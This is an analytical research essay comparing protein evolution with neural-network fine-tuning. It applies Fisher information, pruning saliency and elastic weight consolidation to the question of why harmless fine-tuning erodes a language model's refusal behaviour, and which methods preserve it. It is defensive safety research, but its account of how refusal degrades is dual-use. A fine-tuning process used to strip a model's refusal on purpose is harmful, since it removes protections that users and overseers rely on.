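A susceptibility can differ greatly from an ordinary sensitivity. If a single weight has loss $\tfrac12 h(w-w^*)^2$ and the new data adds a constant slope $g$, the susceptibility with $\phi = w$ is $-g/h$, so the weight moves less when its curvature $h is higher. By Fisher information, however, a weight with higher curvature is more important, because a given change in it raises the loss more. If $\phi$ is instead the behaviour of interest, such as a refusal score, the susceptibility combines how far the new data will move a weight with how much that movement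 changes the behaviour.

*Patterning* (2026) reverses the method, using susceptibilities to choose training data that will produce a desired change inside a network. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups pieces of text by the responses they produce in a model's components. Almost all the groups matched recognisable patterns in the text, but the method found fewer groups in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, than in one with 14 million.

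Researchers appear not to have tested susceptibilities on refusal or emergent misalignment. (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* ranks models by "susceptibility", but there the word means how much their behaviour changed after fine-tuning.) A fairly direct test would be to calculate, one component at a time, how the refusal score should respond to several fine-tuning datasets, then train on each dataset and compare the results with the predictions. The predictions might fail because the theory applies when the data changes slightly and the network has fully adjusted to the change, whereas fine-tuning usually switches to entirely different data and stops after a short time.

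## How far does the comparison with protein evolution hold?

The comparison works well for measuring sensitivity, because the formulas for proteins and networks are nearly the same, but it works badly for predicting change. Natural selection keeps sensitive proteins from changing much, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not protect the weights that refusal is sensitive to.

### Matching the terms

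Researchers already call an ablation a "knockout". The other matches below are inferences, since Mannakee and Gutenkunst wrote only about proteins.

| Protein evolution | Neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gene or protein domain | Component | Genes have natural boundaries, while experimenters choose a component's |
| Knockout | Ablation | The experimenter has to choose a replacement value |
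| Rate constant | Weight | A weight can be negative and has no physical meaning of its own |
| Mutation | Training step | Mutations arise whatever their effects, while training steps follow a slope |
| Purifying selection | A penalty for damaging refusal | Ordinary fine-tuning has none |
| Evolutionary rate | Size of the weight change in fine-tuning | Networks have no good equivalent of dS |

The last row is the weakest match. dN/dS compares the rate of protein-altering changes with the rate of silent ones, which shows how fast a gene would change without selection. Networks have silent changes too, such as the rescaling of a neuron's weights described earlier, but the loss has no slope along them, so plain gradient descent doesn't tend to make them. Without that baseline, we have only the raw size of each weight's change, which depends on how strongly training drove the weight to change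 as well as on what kept it from changing further.

### From sensitivity to the cost of removal

The mathematical link starts with an earlier paper, *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007), which shares an author with the work on dynamical influence. Gutenkunst and colleagues measured how much a biochemical model's behaviour changed when its rate constants changed. They divided the change in each molecule's concentration by that molecule's maximum concentration, squared the result and averaged it over time. The second derivatives of this average with respect to the logarithms of the rate constants form a Fisher information matrix.

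Dynamical influence has the same ingredients, so the next step is an inference from the two formulas. Suppose someone measures a concentration $y$ with a Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The measurement's Fisher information about a rate constant $k$ is $(dy/dk)^2/\sigma^2$. For $\ln k$, which turns absolute changes into percentage changes, the slope is $k$ times as large, and the Fisher information becomes

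$$\left(\frac{dy}{dk}\cdot\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

If the error is the same fraction of every molecule's maximum, $\sigma$ is proportional to $y_{\max}$, and this is the squared bracket in the definition of dynamical influence. Adding up independent measurements spread evenly over each simulation gives $\kappa^2$ times a constant, so squared dynamical influence is, up to that constant, a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix. It measures how easily an observer could detect a small percentage change in the rate constant by watching the network.

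The same change of variable works for a weight. If a weight $w$ has Fisher information $F$, its Fisher information for percentage changes is $w^2F$. A small change $\delta$ to the weight shifts the model's output distribution by about $\tfrac12F\delta^2$. Deleting the weight means setting $\delta=-w$, so it should shift the distribution by about $\tfrac12w^2F$. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) gives this formula for the effect of pruning a weight. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) derives a version for whole features, using a gate that goes from 1 to 0.

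At a minimum where Fisher information and curvature agree, $\tfrac12w^2F$ is also the saliency from "Optimal Brain Damage". A weight's squared sensitivity to percentage changes is then exactly twice the estimated increase in loss from removing it. Sensitivity and removal therefore rank single weights identically as long as the quadratic approximation holds, even though the two measures of importance seemed to conflict in the biological argument.

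The approximation can rank weights correctly even when its estimates are inaccurate. In the earlier two-weight model, it predicts that deleting $w_1$ will shift the output distribution by 0.05 and deleting $w_2$ will shift it by 0.47. The true shifts are 0.07 and 0.83.

Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, compared several ways to rank weights for pruning in two small image classifiers, each trained separately on handwritten digits and on photographs. Ranking weights by Fisher information alone did worse than ranking them by size in three of the four cases. Rankings that combined the two, starting from $|w|\sqrt F$, beat both in all four. Berman and colleagues explain that pruning a weight already close to zero hardly changes it, even if its curvature is high. They also tracked how the Fisher information changed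 as weights moved to zero, but the most exact version of this often added very little.

Ablation and sensitivity rank components differently when the response to small changes near normal strength poorly predicts the effect of complete removal. This happens with a saturated attention head and with the chain of three enzymes. Percentage sensitivities measure changes on a logarithmic scale, where zero is infinitely far away, so there is no general reason to expect them to describe complete loss. Mannakee and Gutenkunst found almost no correlation between dynamical influence and knockout severity, which suggests that sensitivity is often a poor approximation of the effect of losing a protein. But their knockout data recorded effects on the whole organism, while dynamical influence covers only one network, and this difference could also explain the result.

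The estimate also ignores interactions between weights, which matters more for components with many weights. Even without interactions, the method of combining scores can change the ranking. In an invented example, one domain has rate constants with influences of 1 and 0.01, and another has two with influences of 0.2 each. By Mannakee and Gutenkunst's geometric mean, the second domain is twice as influential (0.2 against 0.1). Adding the squares, as one would to estimate the effect of removal, puts the first far ahead (1.0 against 0.08).

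### Why the prediction reverses

Suppose refusal depends on two weights with Fisher information of 100 and 1. If natural selection removed every change that did more than a fixed amount of damage, the first weight could move only a tenth as far as the second, because damage is $\tfrac12F\delta^2$, where $F$ is the Fisher information and $\delta$ is the size of the change. Sensitive parts of proteins change slowly in the same way, because individuals in which those parts changed left fewer offspring.

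Fine-tuning keeps every step that lowers the loss on its own data. If that data contains no harmful requests, a step can ruin refusal without raising the loss. If training moves both weights by 0.1, the sensitive weight causes damage of 0.5 and the other causes 0.005. Here, high sensitivity predicts a large change in behaviour, but not how far the weight itself will move.

This reversal is an inference, but it matches the theory of Springer and colleagues, in which the new task determines where the weights move and the Fisher information determines how that movement affects safety. The fourth-power growth described earlier applies when training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions. If the first steps already point partly along them, damage grows with the square of training time, and nothing pushes the weights back in either case.

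Their experiments with full fine-tuning mostly fit the prediction, but their LoRA experiments did not clearly fit it. Lee, Lee and colleagues also found that fine-tuning affected the refusal direction more than twice as much as a random one, whereas an analogy with conserved proteins would suggest that it should be affected less. This is weaker evidence against the analogy than it seems, because they trained on harmful answers, which directly trains the model not to refuse.

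Some weights are protected by accident. If refusal and the new task depend on the same weight, changing it may raise the new task's loss, and training will avoid those changes. Abilities outside the new data have no such protection, and refusal isn't the only one that degrades. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the accuracy of a Llama model trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions.

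The reversal also calls for a different test. Biologists correlate sensitivity with the amount of change because they can see only the changes that survived. In a fine-tuned network, the same correlation could be zero even if sensitivity predicted very well which changes weaken refusal. The better test is to undo the changes in one component at a time and check whether $\tfrac12F\delta^2$ predicts how much refusal returns.

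### Adding purifying selection

Training can include a penalty for changing sensitive weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced one called elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, to stop a network losing an old task A while it learns a new task B. While the network learns task B, they add to its loss

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(w_i-w_i^{A}\big)^2$$

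where $w_i$ is a weight's current value, $w_i^{A}$ is its value after task A, $F_i$ is its Fisher information on task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more.

They took the idea from the way brains stabilise synapses, so calling it artificial purifying selection is an inference. The algebra supports it. If the new task pulls on a weight with a constant slope $g$, the weight comes to rest where the spring balances the pull, at a distance of $|g|/(\lambda F)$. With $g=1$ and $\lambda=10$, the two weights behave like this:

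| | Sensitive weight ($F=100$) | Other weight ($F=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Change without the penalty (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Damage to the old behaviour | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Change with the penalty | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Damage to the old behaviour | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The sensitive weight now changes least and does the least damage, as in proteins.

On a series of digit-recognition tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that ordinary training made the network forget old tasks, while penalizing changes to every weight equally left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks well and still performed well on the old ones. EWC also let one network learn several of ten Atari games in turn, though not as well as ten separate networks.

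They then checked the Fisher estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network that played a single game. Noise that avoided weights with high Fisher information did less harm than uniform noise, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to weights estimated to have no effect did as much harm as noise that merely avoided the important ones, so the method had underestimated the importance of some weights.

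Natural selection differs here because it acts on a mutation's actual effect on the organism. EWC penalizes a change according to a forecast of its harm, made once before training, so a change that does more harm than forecast incurs no extra penalty. The forecast can also go out of date. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the last layer became much sharper for refusal during fine-tuning, so penalties set beforehand would presumably have been too weak there.

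*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared EWC with other ways of preserving safety training in Llama 2 7B. Two of the alternatives constrain what the model computes but let its weights change freely. Learning without forgetting keeps the final activations on the customer's own data close to those of the safe model. Dark experience replay trains the model to reproduce its original logits on a few hundred stored safety examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning, with the score on the new task in brackets.

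| Method | School mathematics | Sentiment of film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |

EWC helped in all three cases, but it left most of the damage on mathematics and reduced the new skill by more than half on programming. Replay is closer to real selection because it keeps testing the behaviour itself. The lack of safety examples during training can't fully explain EWC's poor results, since learning without forgetting also had none and did far better on two of the three tasks. But learning without forgetting failed when a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, with 55.6% of answers unsafe, compared with 3.5% for replay.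 Alssum and colleagues did not test EWC on data of this kind.

Engineers still use the penalty and its variants. *Act on What You See* (2026) uses EWC to keep a robot from forgetting how to move politely around people when it later learns to brake before collisions. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) penalises changes to guard models' activations along safety-related directions and updates the strength of each penalty every 50 steps, which should help with outdated forecasts. The paper calls these strengths Fisher weights, but its formula averages the squared activation along each direction. That measures how strongly the model uses a direction, which need not match how sensitive the model's behaviour is to that direction.

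### Other differences between mutation and training

A neural network's sensitivities are much easier to trust than a protein's. Mannakee and Gutenkunst had to rely on models of biochemical networks, and two models of the same domains often disagreed. A gradient is computed on the neural network itself and is exact apart from rounding. Researchers still have to choose the texts and estimate averages from a limited number of them, but a weak result would be harder to blame on a bad model.

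Mutations are also random with respect to their effects, while every training step has a direction. Average sensitivity is therefore a better guide to damage from mutations than from training. Direction also makes repair easier, whereas a population that has lost a function can recover it only if the right mutation occurs. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

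Finally, a protein's different jobs often belong to different domains, whereas one weight may contribute to almost everything a model does. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information for pairs of tasks and found that similar tasks relied on much the same weights throughout the network, while dissimilar tasks used different weights in the early layers but shared those near the output. If refusal also shares weights with other abilities, protecting it will restrict what else the model can learn.

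### Sloppiness in neural networks

Protein models and neural networks clearly share sloppiness. Gutenkunst and colleagues found it in all 17 biological models they examined. In all but one, the most sensitive combination of parameters had an eigenvalue over a million times that of the least sensitive. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations, and the sensitive combinations usually mixed many parameters. A score for one rate constant at a time, such as dynamical influence, does not capture this mixing, and neither does the diagonal Fisher information in EWC.

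Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that neural networks also have a few sensitive directions and a huge number of nearly irrelevant ones. They describe an experiment that followed many image classifiers, with 0.6 to 50 million weights, through training. Although the networks differed in design and training method, their predictions moved through the same small region of the space of possible predictions. Fifty dimensions captured 98% of the differences between the networks' predictions, measured by how well the distances between them were preserved.

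The cause seems to differ, though. A biological model is sloppy because its equations allow only a limited range of behaviour. A large network can fit even random labels, so Mao and colleagues argue that its sloppiness comes from the data, in which a few patterns account for most of the variation. They prove this for linear models, whose training looks similar to that of deep networks. If they are right, a network's sensitive directions depend partly on the data, so directions measured on one set of harmful requests may not carry over to another.

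The eigenvalues from the two fields shouldn't be compared directly, because biologists usually calculate them for percentage changes in the parameters and network researchers for absolute changes. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out that eigenvalues depend on how the parameters are written. The shared region that Mao and colleagues describe lies in the space of predictions, and many different sets of weights can give the same predictions. Its existence therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning will change the weights in only a few directions, or that those will be the directions refusal depends on.
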